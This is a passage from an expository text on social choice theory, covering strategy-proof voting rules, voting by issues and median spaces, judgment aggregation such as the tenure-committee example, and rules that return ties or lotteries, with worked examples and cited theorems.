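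Choosing a landfill site involves the opposite kind of preference. If the possible sites lie along a road, each resident has one worst location and likes a site more the further it is from there. These preferences are called single-dipped, and each resident's favourite site is one end of the road or the other. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, start from the known result that a unanimous, strategy-proof rule can then choose only one end or the other, even though a site in the middle can be an efficient compromise. If the rule also treats residents equally, it picks the right-hand end when the number who prefer that end reaches some threshold.

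Basu Mallik and colleagues then allow the group to choose a set of sites, provided that each chosen site is somebody's favourite. The result can now be the left end, both ends or the right end. A strategy-proof rule that treats residents equally has two thresholds. With nine residents and thresholds of four and seven, the left end wins if fewer than four prefer the right, the right end wins if at least seven do, and otherwise the group chooses both.

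No group can manipulate these rules. Each resident wants the result as far to one side as possible, so nobody has a peak in the middle that they could move the result toward by lying. Order-preservation alone is then equivalent to strategy-proofness, as with two outcomes.

When outcomes lie on a closed curve, none is lowest or highest. Suppose Ada and Ben must place a jetty on the shore of a round lake, and each wants it as close as possible to a favourite point. Ada's is due east and Ben's is due north. They agree to build it halfway between the points they report, measured along the shorter stretch of shore. If both report honestly, the jetty goes north-east. But if Ada reports a point 80 degrees south of east, it goes only 5 degrees north of east, much closer to her favourite point.

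Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* that every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous reports is a dictatorship when the possible outcomes form the whole boundary of a solid shape in two or more dimensions and that boundary contains no straight segment. The theorem assumes that each voter wants the outcome as far as possible in some direction, which on a circle or sphere is the same as wanting it close to a favourite point.

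If voters still want to go as far as possible in their own direction but the group may also choose points inside the shape, a weighted average of their favourite points is strategy-proof. Ada's report affects only her share of the average, and her honest report already moves that share as far east as possible. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 was manipulable because Cora's peak was short of the end of the scale, so she could offset the other votes by reporting a number beyond her peak.

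### Majority rule when there is a Condorcet winner

When the number of voters is odd and preferences are single-peaked on a line, the median peak is the Condorcet winner. We can weaken this assumption by requiring only that the profile of strict rankings have a Condorcet winner, rather than restricting each voter's ranking. The rule then chooses that winner.

No voter or group can manipulate this rule within the permitted profiles. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and everyone in a group prefers y to x. The majority that ranks x above y contains no member of the group, so x still beats y whatever the group reports, and y cannot become the Condorcet winner.

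Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, consider profiles that have a Condorcet winner. They show that for an odd number of voters and at least three outcomes, choosing that winner is the only onto, strategy-proof rule apart from dictatorship. Moulin's other rules are not strategy-proof here because voters can misreport in more ways on this larger domain. Suppose x, y and z lie on a line in that order, two voters rank y first, and the third has the ranking zxy. The rule that picks the leftmost favourite chooses y. If the third voter reports xyz instead, the rule chooses x, which that voter prefers to y. Both profiles are in the domain because y is the Condorcet winner in each.

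In *Correction to "A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule"* (2016), Campbell and Kelly repair an error in the proof and note that the result is false for even numbers of voters. With two voters, for example, a Condorcet winner exists only if both rank the same outcome first. Neither voter can then change their first choice alone without leaving the permitted profiles, so even a rule that ignores the shared favourite can be strategy-proof. Requiring equal treatment of voters and outcomes excludes such rules. Campbell and Kelly proved that, with this requirement, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule for at least four outcomes and at least three voters, whether the number of voters is odd or even. *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule* (Powers and Wells, 2023) settled the case they had left open, that of three outcomes and a number of voters divisible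 by four.

An election must produce a result even when there is no Condorcet winner, and every way of choosing the result in that case creates an opportunity to gain by lying. Suppose the group then chooses the alphabetically first outcome. Ada's true ranking is acb, Ben's is bca and Cora's is cab. The Condorcet winner is c, which beats both a and b by two votes to one. If Ada reports abc instead, the majority preferences form a cycle, and her favourite, a, wins.

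## Deciding several connected yes-or-no questions

The median fee is the highest one that a majority of ballots equal or exceed, so a group can find it by voting on "at least 30", "at least 31" and so on. Many strategy-proof rules likewise break the choice of an outcome into yes-or-no questions and decide each one separately, but the answers are not always consistent with each other.

### Voting by issues

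Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I* (2007), describe outcomes by their properties. A property, such as "the fee is at least 30", holds for some outcomes and not for others. The list of properties must include each property's negation, and any two outcomes must differ in at least one property. A property and its negation form an issue.

Under voting by issues, each voter names a favourite outcome, which counts as a vote for every property of that outcome. Each property has its own family of winning coalitions, the sets of voters who can carry it. These families must meet two conditions:

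- A coalition that can carry a property can still carry it after another voter joins.
- A coalition can carry a property exactly when the remaining voters cannot carry its negation.

The result is the outcome that has every property the voters carry, if there is one.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied rules by which voters choose a set of objects, such as new members for a club, and each object has its own family of winning coalitions. Preferences are separable if whether a voter wants an object does not depend on which other objects the group chooses. When preferences are separable, these rules are the only strategy-proof rules under which every set of objects can win. When outcomes lie on a line, Moulin's phantoms are easier to use, but *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) points out that voting by issues extends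 to outcomes with several dimensions.

Properties also let us define single-peaked preferences without a line. An outcome y lies between x and z if y has every property that x and z share. A preference is single-peaked if the voter prefers y to z whenever y lies between z and her favourite. For fees this is the usual definition, and for the club it amounts to separability. Nehring and Puppe call a set of single-peaked preferences rich if it meets two conditions:

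- If no other outcome lies between x and y, some preference ranks x first and y second.
- If y does not lie between x and z, some preference ranks x first and z above y.

### Monotone in properties

A rule f is monotone in properties if, for all profiles P and Q and every property H, f(Q) has H whenever

- f(P) has H, and
- every voter whose favourite has H at P also has a favourite with H at Q.

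This condition implies monotonicity, because extra votes for H can never switch the result away from H. It also implies independence. If exactly the same voters support H at P and at Q, the two results must agree on H, even if voters have changed their minds about other issues. Each issue therefore has its own order-preserving rule, which uses only the votes on that issue.

**Theorem.** On a rich set of single-peaked preferences, a rule that uses only the voters' favourites is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone in properties.

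*A rule that is monotone in properties is strategy-proof.* Let p be a voter's favourite, r the result when she votes honestly and s the result when she casts a false ballot. Suppose p and s share a property H. The voter supports H when she is honest, so H has at least as much support then as when she lies. Since s has H, r must have it too. So r has every property that p and s share, which means it lies between them or equals one of them. She therefore likes r at least as much as s.

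*A strategy-proof rule is monotone in properties.* Suppose a rule is not monotone in properties. If we change the ballots one at a time, at some step a single voter makes the result lose a property H without withdrawing support from H. If the favourite on her new ballot has H, a voter who truly has that favourite can restore H by submitting the old ballot. If it lacks H, so does the favourite on her old ballot, and a voter who truly has that old favourite can remove H by submitting the new ballot. In both cases, the honest result lacks a property that the voter's favourite shares with the result of the lie, so the honest result is not between them. Because the set of preferences is rich, some voter with that favourite prefers the result of the lie.

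Nehring and Puppe also prove that every onto, strategy-proof rule on such a set uses only the voters' favourites, so all these rules are forms of voting by issues.

### When the verdicts fit together

Voting by issues can fail to produce any outcome, for example when the neighbours choose between asphalt, brick and gravel by a majority vote on each one.

| Voter | Favourite | Asphalt? | Brick? | Gravel? |
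|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | asphalt | yes | no | no |
| Ben | brick | no | yes | no |
| Cora | gravel | no | no | yes |
| Majority | | no | no | no |

Two of the three voters reject each material, so nothing is left.

Other quotas don't help. Suppose each material has its own quota of votes. Any two quotas must add up to at least four, or three voters could choose two materials at once. All three quotas then add up to at least six, and three votes can always split so that every material misses its quota.

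Nehring and Puppe give a general test for this problem. A critical family is a set of properties that no outcome can have all at once, but if we drop any one of them, some outcome has all the rest. A property and its negation always form a critical family. In the example, "not asphalt", "not brick" and "not gravel" form another.

The **Intersection Property** requires that whenever we pick, for each property in a critical family, a coalition that can carry it, at least one voter belongs to all the coalitions we picked.

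Voting by issues produces an outcome at every profile if and only if it satisfies the Intersection Property. Suppose the Intersection Property holds, but the voters carry a contradictory set of properties at some profile. That set contains a critical family. By the Intersection Property, some voter belongs to all the coalitions that carried the properties in this family. Her favourite outcome therefore has all of these properties, which is impossible because no outcome does.

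If the Intersection Property fails, some choice of coalitions for a critical family has no common member, so each voter is missing from at least one of them. Suppose each voter's favourite has every property in the family except one carried by a coalition she does not belong to. Every coalition then supports its own property, so the voters carry the whole contradictory family. In the paving example, the coalitions {Ben, Cora}, {Ada, Cora} and {Ada, Ben} have no common member.

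### Unrestricted preferences as a special case

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows from this test. Take three outcomes, a, b and c, and let the properties be "is a", "is not a", and likewise for b and c. No outcome lies between two others. For example, b is not between a and c because they share the property "is not b", which b lacks. Every ranking is therefore single-peaked, so any onto, strategy-proof rule is voting by issues with the Intersection Property. We can now find the dictator in three steps.

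1. **The same coalitions can carry every property.** Suppose coalition C can carry "is a". The other voters cannot carry "is b", because they have no member in common with C, so C can carry "is not b". The others cannot carry "is not c" either, because the three "is not" properties form a critical family. So C can carry "is c". Continuing in this way, we find that C can also carry "is not a", "is b" and "is not c".
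2. **The overlap of two winning coalitions wins.** Suppose C and D win but their overlap does not. Then the voters outside the overlap form a winning coalition. No voter belongs to C, D and this third coalition, which contradicts the Intersection Property.
3. **One voter decides everything.** By step 2, the overlap of all the winning coalitions wins, so it has at least one member, say Ben. The coalition of everybody except Ben does not contain him, so it loses. Ben alone therefore wins on every issue.

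With more than three outcomes, the same argument works if we let the whole group carry "is not d" and the other extra properties.

Nehring and Puppe prove a more general theorem, showing that there must be a dictator even when far fewer preferences are possible. The theorem requires only that, for any two outcomes x and y, some possible ranking puts x first and y second. With ten outcomes, 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings can be enough to meet this condition.

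Their theorem also applies to a group dividing a fixed budget, in whole units, among three or more public goods. It assumes that each voter's total benefit is the sum of her benefits from each good, and that each extra unit of a good benefits her no more than the one before. With only two goods, the possible budgets lie on a line and median rules avoid the problem.

### Median spaces

In a group with an odd number of members, any two majorities share a voter, but three majorities may have no voter common to all of them. Majority voting on every issue is therefore consistent exactly when every critical family contains just two properties. Nehring and Puppe prove that this condition holds exactly when any three outcomes have a median, an outcome that lies between each pair of them. Such a set of outcomes is called a median space. With three voters, majority voting on each issue then selects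 the median of the voters' favourite outcomes, which beats each of those favourites by two votes to one.

Lines, trees and lists of unconnected yes-or-no questions are all median spaces, and so are lists in which one answer can force another. Suppose a group of countries must choose which policy areas to decide by majority vote, and it cannot include defence without foreign policy. The only critical family this restriction adds is "defence in" and "foreign policy out". These cannot both win majorities, because at least one country would then have supported both, and its ballot would be inconsistent.

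Majority voting on each question can fail when the answers to two questions force the answer to a third. Suppose a club must admit at least one of three candidates, and each of three voters wants a different candidate and nobody else. A majority then rejects each candidate. The club can avoid this by admitting one named candidate on a single vote and still requiring two votes for each of the others. This rule is strategy-proof for separable preferences, but it favours the named candidate.

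Some unequal treatment of this kind is unavoidable outside median spaces, because any onto, strategy-proof rule that treats voters equally must require at least a two-thirds majority for some property.

Median spaces can also appear where preferences over single outcomes are restricted. A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings for which majority preferences never form a cycle, and it is closed if it also contains the majority rankings it produces. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2015) shows that every closed Condorcet domain has the structure of a median space. Every such domain therefore has a large class of strategy-proof rules.

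The choice of properties can determine whether a good rule exists. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, illustrate this with collective rankings that allow ties. If the issues have the form "is a at least as good as b?", only dictatorships satisfy monotonicity and independence. If each issue is instead whether a given set of outcomes fills the bottom places, majority voting on every issue works and gives the co-majority rule described earlier. A designer should therefore ask whether the group needs independence on those particular issues, or whether another description of the same outcomes would serve as well.

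### The tenure committee

In judgment aggregation, the members of a group accept or reject logically linked propositions. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), use the example of a university committee that must judge whether a candidate is good at teaching, good at research and deserving of tenure. Under the university's rule, a candidate deserves tenure if and only if they are good at both teaching and research. Suppose the committee members are Ada, Ben and Cora.

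| Member | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Accept the university's rule? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cora | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. Two procedures avoid this. Under premise-based voting, the committee votes on teaching and research and derives its tenure decision from the results, so the candidate gets tenure. Under conclusion-based voting, the committee votes only on tenure, and the candidate is denied it.

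Under premise-based voting, Cora can manipulate the outcome. If she falsely votes against the candidate's research, the committee rejects it by two votes to one and has to refuse tenure, as she thinks it should. Ben could achieve the same by falsely voting against the candidate's teaching. Under conclusion-based voting, neither can gain by voting dishonestly, because their honest votes already count against tenure.

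### Which rules members cannot manipulate

Dietrich and List say that a member can manipulate a rule on a proposition if the collective verdict differs from her own view when she votes honestly but would match it if she cast a false ballot.

**Theorem.** If members may submit any complete and consistent set of judgments, nobody can manipulate a rule on any proposition if and only if the rule is independent and monotonic.

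These are the two conditions that "monotone in properties" contains, applied to propositions.

The earlier proof for two outcomes shows that a false vote on the proposition itself never helps if the rule is monotonic, and helps at some profile if it is not. Independence ensures that false votes on other propositions cannot help either.

If independence fails, we can change the ballots one at a time, keeping everyone's view of the proposition the same, until one member's change flips the verdict. Her two ballots express the same view of the proposition, but only one of them leads to a verdict that agrees with it. If her honest ballot is the other one, she gains by switching ballots.

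Premise-based voting violates independence because the verdict on tenure changes when Cora switches from her honest ballot to her false one, even though she opposes tenure on both. It satisfies monotonicity if all members accept the university's rule. A member who switches to supporting tenure must then also approve of the candidate's teaching and research, which can only help the candidate.

*It all depends on independence* (Eckert and Herzberg, 2009) shows that independence and monotonicity together amount to the single requirement that a group may switch from rejecting a proposition to accepting it only if at least one member has made the same switch. This is the counterpart of Eliaz's preference reversal.

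### Links that force a dictator

The agenda is the list of propositions on which the group must decide. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, combined with other propositions from the agenda, implies the second. These other propositions must be compatible with the first proposition and with the negation of the second. For example, "good at teaching" conditionally entails "deserves tenure", given "good at research" and the university's rule. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of such entailments leads from every proposition to every other one, leaving aside propositions that are always true or always false. The tenure agenda is path-connected if the committee also votes on the university's rule.

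**Theorem.** On a path-connected agenda, dictatorships are the only rules that

- accept every profile of complete and consistent judgments,
- always return complete and consistent verdicts,
- can accept and can reject each proposition that is neither always true nor always false, and
- give no member an opportunity to manipulate.

The proof resembles the one for unrestricted preferences. If a coalition can get one proposition accepted, it can also get accepted any other proposition that the first conditionally entails, so the same coalitions win on every proposition in the agenda. In the proof for unrestricted preferences, "is not b" entailed "is c" in this way, given "is not a".

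Comparisons between three or more outcomes also form a path-connected agenda. Every reasonable ranking rule other than a dictatorship therefore lets some voter get a better result on some pair by lying. Lederer notes that preventing this is a much stronger requirement than strategy-proofness based on Kemeny distance, because it forbids a lie that improves the result on one pair even if it worsens the result on several others.

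The same difficulty arises with linked numbers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) consider three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two.

| Expert | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | Total output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
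| 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

The medians of the first two columns imply a total of 2,756, not 2,900. The panel could calculate the total from these two medians, as in premise-based voting. But expert 1, who believes the total is 2,900, could then raise the result from 2,756 to 2,862 by claiming that there are 27 million workers.

Dietrich and List prove that no rule can meet five conditions at once if some contradiction involves at least three issues and disappears when any one of them is dropped. The rule would have to accept all consistent estimates, return consistent results, treat the experts equally, be neutral between two competing sets of estimates, and give nobody an opportunity to manipulate the result.

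### Opportunity and motive

These theorems concern opportunities to manipulate, but whether a member uses one depends on what she knows about the other ballots and on what she wants. Dietrich and List distinguish outcome-oriented members, who care only about the verdict on the conclusion, from reason-oriented members, who care only about the verdicts on the premises. The table shows what Cora's lie achieves under premise-based voting.

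| | Teaching | Research | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora's own view | no | yes | no |
| Verdicts if she is honest | yes | yes | yes |
| Verdicts if she votes against both premises | yes | no | no |

Cora gains if she is outcome-oriented, but loses if she is reason-oriented, because the committee no longer agrees with her about research. Premise-based voting is strategy-proof when every member is reason-oriented.

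When every member is outcome-oriented, the two procedures can lead to the same decision on tenure. Under premise-based voting, a member who favours tenure does best to vote yes on both premises, and one who opposes it does best to vote no on both. So Ada votes yes twice, Ben and Cora vote no twice, and the committee refuses tenure, as it would have under conclusion-based voting. But the committee has officially found the candidate poor at both teaching and research, although a majority thinks the candidate is good at each.

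A member may even want the group to accept something she believes is false. In Dietrich and List's example, the owner of an oil company believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because accepting it would lead to higher taxes. She may therefore lie even under an independent and monotonic rule. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if no member ever prefers one result to another that matches her beliefs on all the same propositions and at least one more.

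### Ways out and their costs

Voting only on the conclusion (conclusion-based voting) prevents manipulation, but the committee then gives no official reasons for its decision. This is a serious drawback if the candidate may appeal or if later committees will treat the decision as a precedent.

It can also make the decision less accurate. Suppose each member judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A candidate who is good at both teaching and research gets tenure 61% of the time under premise-based voting and 49% under conclusion-based voting. But premise-based voting also gives tenure to 17% of candidates who are good at only one of them, compared with 11% under conclusion-based voting. The better procedure therefore depends on which mistake is worse.

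A group can guarantee consistent verdicts that nobody can manipulate by requiring a **supermajority**. It accepts a proposition only if more than n − n/z of its n members do, where z is the size of the largest minimal contradiction on the agenda. A minimal contradiction is an inconsistent set of propositions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) works out such thresholds for a range of consistency requirements.

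In the tenure case, the largest minimal contradiction consists of four propositions: good at teaching, good at research, the university's rule and no tenure. So z = 4, and a proposition needs more than three quarters of the votes to pass. If all four passed, each would have been rejected by fewer than a quarter of the members, so at least one member would have accepted all four, which no consistent member can do. Exactly three quarters is not enough, because four members could each reject a different proposition, and all four propositions would still pass.

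With three members, more than three quarters means all three. Ada, Ben and Cora all agree only on the university's rule, so they reach no verdict on teaching, research or tenure. Treating undecided propositions as rejected can bring the contradiction back. In a committee of twelve, suppose two members reject the candidate's teaching, two others reject the research and another two reject the university's rule. Each proposition passes with ten votes, but only six members support tenure, so tenure counts as rejected.

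**The committee could stop voting on the connection between the propositions.** If the university imposes its rule, the agenda is no longer path-connected and the committee can avoid a dictator. But the quota inequalities in Nehring and Puppe's 2010 paper leave only one complete, consistent and non-manipulable procedure that treats members equally. It accepts each of the propositions on teaching, research and tenure only if every member does, and otherwise rejects it. Any one member can therefore block tenure, and the committee would find this candidate poor at teaching even though two of its three members disagree.

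**Agreement on what the main disagreement is.** Majority voting on each proposition works if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority verdicts then match the middle member's ballot. Ada, Ben and Cora cannot be lined up this way, because whoever was in the middle would be alone in supporting tenure or alone in rejecting the candidate's teaching or research. Discussion before the vote may produce such a line, but a designer cannot count on it.

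**Preventing only some manipulations.** Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, look for rules that always return consistent verdicts and keep the majority verdicts whenever these are consistent. They require that no member can gain by lying if the majority verdicts are consistent on the honest ballots or after the lie. The Kemeny rule, which picks the consistent set of judgments that disagrees least with the ballots in total, meets this requirement. So if a group uses the Kemeny rule and the submitted ballots produce consistent majority verdicts, it knows that no single member gained by lying.

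This guarantee assumes that members care equally about every proposition. On the tenure ballots, the Kemeny rule produces a three-way tie between the members' own judgments. Suppose the tie-break favours Ada's, so that the candidate gets tenure. If Cora votes against both premises, the majority verdicts become consistent and the committee refuses tenure. She gains nothing by Botan and Endriss's measure, because the result still disagrees with her on two propositions. But if she cares only about the tenure decision, she has manipulated the vote to get the result she wants.

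## Rules that return ties or lotteries

A rule that must return one winner cannot always be fair. If Ada prefers a to b and Ben prefers b to a, an alphabetical tie-break favours a, and a casting vote favours the voter who holds it. A rule could instead return both outcomes as tied winners, or a lottery that gives each a chance of one half. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a single winner, so it does not cover such rules.

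Whether rules that return ties or lotteries are strategy-proof depends on how voters compare sets or lotteries. In the earlier example, Ada, Ben and Cora have the ballots acb, bca and cab, and Ada can turn a win for c into a majority cycle by reporting abc. If the group then declares a three-way tie, Ada has exchanged c, her second choice, for a tie that also includes her favourite and her last choice. If the group breaks ties by a fair draw, and she values a at 1, c at t and b at 0, the tie is worth (1 + t)/3 to her, which is more than t if t is below one half. If she has no idea how the group will break the tie, she cannot tell whether she has gained.

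### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) studies decision schemes, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each profile of strict rankings. A scheme is strategy-proof if a false ballot never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking. Equivalently, for every k, an honest ballot gives the voter's k favourite outcomes at least as high a total probability as any false ballot.

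Two conditions together are equivalent to strategy-proofness:

- A scheme is **nonperverse** if moving an outcome up one place on a ballot never lowers its chance. This is monotonicity in probabilities.
- A scheme is **localized** if swapping two neighbouring outcomes on a ballot never changes the chance of any other outcome. Whatever one of the two gains, the other loses. It follows that a voter who reorders only their top k outcomes among themselves, and the rest among themselves, leaves the total chance of the top k unchanged.

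When every chance is 0 or 1, the two conditions amount to strong monotonicity, so this equivalence extends Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem to lotteries.

*A strategy-proof scheme is both localized and non-perverse.* If a scheme is not localized, two ballots with the same top k outcomes in different orders can give those outcomes different total probabilities. Suppose a voter's true ranking is the ballot with the lower total, and the voter values the top k outcomes at almost 1 each and the rest at almost 0. That voter does better by casting the other ballot. If a scheme is localized but perverse, some voter can shift probability from y to x by raising y past x on the ballot. A voter who truly prefers x to y gains by doing so.

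A scheme that meets both conditions is strategy-proof. We can turn an honest ballot into any false one by repeatedly swapping adjacent outcomes, each time moving one above another that the voter truly prefers. Each swap can only move probability from the outcome the voter prefers to the other one, so the voter never gains.

Gibbard's main theorem describes all the schemes that pass this test. A scheme is unilateral if only one voter's ballot ever affects the lottery, and duple if only two fixed outcomes can ever win.

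**Theorem.** A decision scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it is a probability mixture of schemes that are localized, nonperverse, and either unilateral or duple.

A probability mixture selects one of the schemes at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots. Honest voting is best under each scheme, so it is also best under the mixture.

The proof of the other direction uses the fact that swaps of different pairs do not interfere. Suppose Ada raises y past its neighbour x, and Ben swaps some other pair. If Ben's pair does not include y, his swap does not change y's chance, whether Ada has made her swap or not, so her swap adds the same amount to y's chance in both cases. If his pair includes y, it does not include x, so the same argument shows that x's loss from Ada's swap is unchanged, and that loss equals y's gain. The effect of Ada's swap therefore depends only on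 her own ballot and on how the others order x and y. Gibbard shows that this effect is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on Ada's ballot and one that depends only on how everybody orders x and y. Parts of the first kind add up to unilateral schemes, and parts of the second kind add up to duple ones.

### Random dictatorship

The simplest strategy-proof scheme draws one ballot at random and chooses its top outcome. Another of Gibbard's examples draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the earlier example on paving materials, Ada ranks asphalt, brick, gravel; Ben ranks brick, asphalt, gravel; and Cora ranks gravel, brick, asphalt. The first scheme gives each material a 1/3 chance. The second gives brick a 2/3 chance, because it beats both other materials, and asphalt a 1/3 chance, because it beats only gravel.

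| Scheme | Asphalt | Brick | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot, all honest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random ballot, Cora ranks brick first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Random pair, all honest | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Cora gained under plurality by falsely ranking brick, her second choice, first. The same lie hurts her under the random-ballot scheme, because it moves a one-third chance of winning from her favourite to brick.

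The random-pair scheme gives brick, the Condorcet winner, a better chance, but it is not Pareto efficient. If all three neighbours ranked brick first and asphalt second, the scheme would still choose asphalt whenever it drew asphalt and gravel.

Suppose an outcome must have no chance of being chosen if all voters prefer some other outcome. With three or more outcomes, this rules out every duple part of the mixture, because both of its outcomes must have no chance when everyone prefers a third. Each unilateral part must be a dictatorship. If a part that uses only Ada's ballot gave y some chance when she ranks x above y, y would keep that chance even if everyone else also ranked x above y, which would break the requirement. This leaves random dictatorship, where each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator. If the scheme treats voters equally, those chances are equal.

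A stronger standard of efficiency requires that no other lottery be better for every voter. Random dictatorship fails this standard. Suppose Ada and Cora each value their favourite material at 1, brick at 0.8 and their last choice at 0. The random draw is worth 0.6 to each of them, while brick for certain is worth 0.8. Brick is also Ben's favourite, so all three would prefer it to the draw. Gibbard proves that with three or more outcomes, the only strategy-proof schemes that meet this standard are ordinary dictatorships.

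### Set-monotonicity

Kelly (1977) introduced a very cautious way to compare the sets of winners that a rule may return. In Kelly's sense, a voter prefers set X to set Y if they like every member of X at least as much as every member of Y, and like at least one member of X more than some member of Y. A voter with the ranking abc prefers {a} to {a, b}, and {a, b} to {b, c}, but cannot compare {b} with {a, c}. This comparison suits voters who know nothing about how the group will break a tie.

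A rule is Kelly-strategy-proof if no voter can get a set they prefer in this sense by lying. The condition is weak, but many familiar rules still fail it. Plurality fails if it returns ties, because the voter with the ranking cba in the earlier seven-voter example can replace {a, b} with {b}. Brandt notes that Borda's method and Copeland's rule fail too.

Brandt's set-monotonicity guarantees Kelly-strategy-proofness. It requires the set of winners to stay the same when a voter moves a losing outcome down and, more generally, whenever no outcome has overtaken a winner. For rules with a single winner, this is strong monotonicity.

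**Theorem.** If voters may have any ranking without ties, every set-monotone rule is Kelly-strategy-proof.

The proof again uses a test ballot. Suppose Ben's honest ballot produces the set X, his false ballot produces Y, and he prefers Y to X in Kelly's sense. Let m be the member of Y that he truly likes least. The test ballot first lists m and everything he truly prefers to m, in the order they have on the false ballot. It then lists everything else, in the order of the honest ballot.

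- If Ben switches from his honest ballot to the test ballot, nothing overtakes any member of X, since each of them is either m or in the lower part. So the result is still X.
- If he switches from his false ballot to the test ballot, nothing overtakes any member of Y, since all of them are in the upper part. So the result is still Y.

X and Y are different sets, so this is a contradiction. The argument also applies to groups if each member switches to their own test ballot.

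Several set-monotone rules elect the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. The table compares four of them on the ballots abcd, dabc and cdab, which have no Condorcet winner. We assume an odd number of voters, so no head-to-head vote ends in a tie.

| Rule | Winners | Result on these ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet rule | the Condorcet winner, or every outcome if there is none | a, b, c, d |
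| Top cycle | the smallest set whose members all beat every outcome outside it | a, b, c, d |
| Minimal covering set | the smallest set such that, for every outcome y outside it, some member beats y and everything in the set that y beats | a, c, d |
| Bipartisan set | the outcomes that two parties might propose in the equilibrium of a game where each proposes one and the majority's preferred proposal wins | a, c, d |

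The top cycle includes b even though all three voters prefer a to b. The other two rules exclude b because a beats both b and c, and c is the only outcome b beats.

The top cycle is set-monotone. If a voter lowers a loser, every winner still beats that loser, and the majorities among the winners do not change. So the winners are still the smallest set whose members beat everything outside it.

In the opening example, the top cycle returns {c} when Ada is honest and all three outcomes when she lies. She does not prefer the larger set in Kelly's sense, because it contains b, which she ranks below c. So if voters compare ties this cautiously, majority rule no longer has the earlier problem that every way of choosing a single winner in a cycle rewards some lie.

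Voters can compare more sets if they know that a chair will break ties using a strict ranking but do not know the ranking. A voter then prefers a set X to a set Y in Fishburn's sense if the chair's choice from X would be at least as good for the voter as the choice from Y under every possible ranking, and better under some. In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, Brandt and Lederer (2021) consider rules that use only the sizes of the pairwise majorities and let every outcome win alone at some profile. They show that, under mild further conditions, the top cycle is the only such rule that is strategy-proof in Fishburn's sense.

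### Strong monotonicity for sets

We can also apply strong monotonicity to each winner separately. An outcome in the winning set must stay there if nothing overtakes it, though others may join or leave. The top cycle violates this version. All three outcomes tie on the ballots abc, bca and cab. If the second voter switches to cba, c wins alone, so a drops out even though nothing has overtaken it. The example does not violate set-monotonicity, because the voter swapped b and c, which were both winners before the switch.

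In *Monotonicity Implies Strategy-Proofness for Correspondences* (2000), Nehring proved that this version of monotonicity also limits what voters can gain by lying. On sufficiently rich sets of preferences, no voter can lie to obtain a set in which they strictly prefer every member to every member of the honest result.

A short argument shows why when voters may submit any strict ranking. Suppose a lie changes the result from X to Y, and the voter truly prefers every member of Y to every member of X. Construct a test ballot whose upper part contains the outcomes the voter truly likes at least as much as the worst member of Y, in their honest order. The remaining outcomes go below, in the order of the false ballot. Some outcome must win with this test ballot. If it is in the upper part, nothing overtakes it when the voter switches to the honest ballot, so it must belong to X, but X has no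 members in the upper part. If it is in the lower part, nothing overtakes it when the voter switches to the false ballot, so it must belong to Y, but all of Y is in the upper part.

Nehring's guarantee is slightly weaker than Kelly's. It does not prevent a voter from replacing {a, b} with {a} by lying, because the two sets share a. But it applies to every rule that a designer can achieve through Nash equilibrium, because all such rules are strongly monotonic.

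### When voters may be indifferent

Most of these positive results depend on strict rankings. Brandt proved that if voters may be indifferent between outcomes, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner alone is Kelly-strategy-proof when there are three or more outcomes and enough voters.

In *Voting with Ties*, Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018) prove a similar result with only three voters. They assume that a rule uses only the majority margin for each pair of outcomes (the number of voters who prefer one minus the number who prefer the other) and never chooses an outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. In the table, parentheses mark ties, so b(ac) ranks b first and a and c equal last. The proof shows that if the rule is Kelly-strategy-proof, b is among the winners at all five profiles.

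| Profile | Ada | Ben | Cora | Why b is among the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | cab | bca | Some outcome wins, and by symmetry we can call it b |
| 2 | abc | cab | b(ac) | Otherwise Cora would submit bca to bring b back |
| 3 | abc | (ac)b | bca | The margins are the same as at profile 2 |
| 4 | abc | acb | bca | Otherwise Ben, at profile 3, would submit acb to remove b |
| 5 | abc | (abc) | (abc) | The margins are the same as at profile 4 |

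At profile 5, Ada prefers a to b and the others are indifferent, so b must not win. This is a contradiction.

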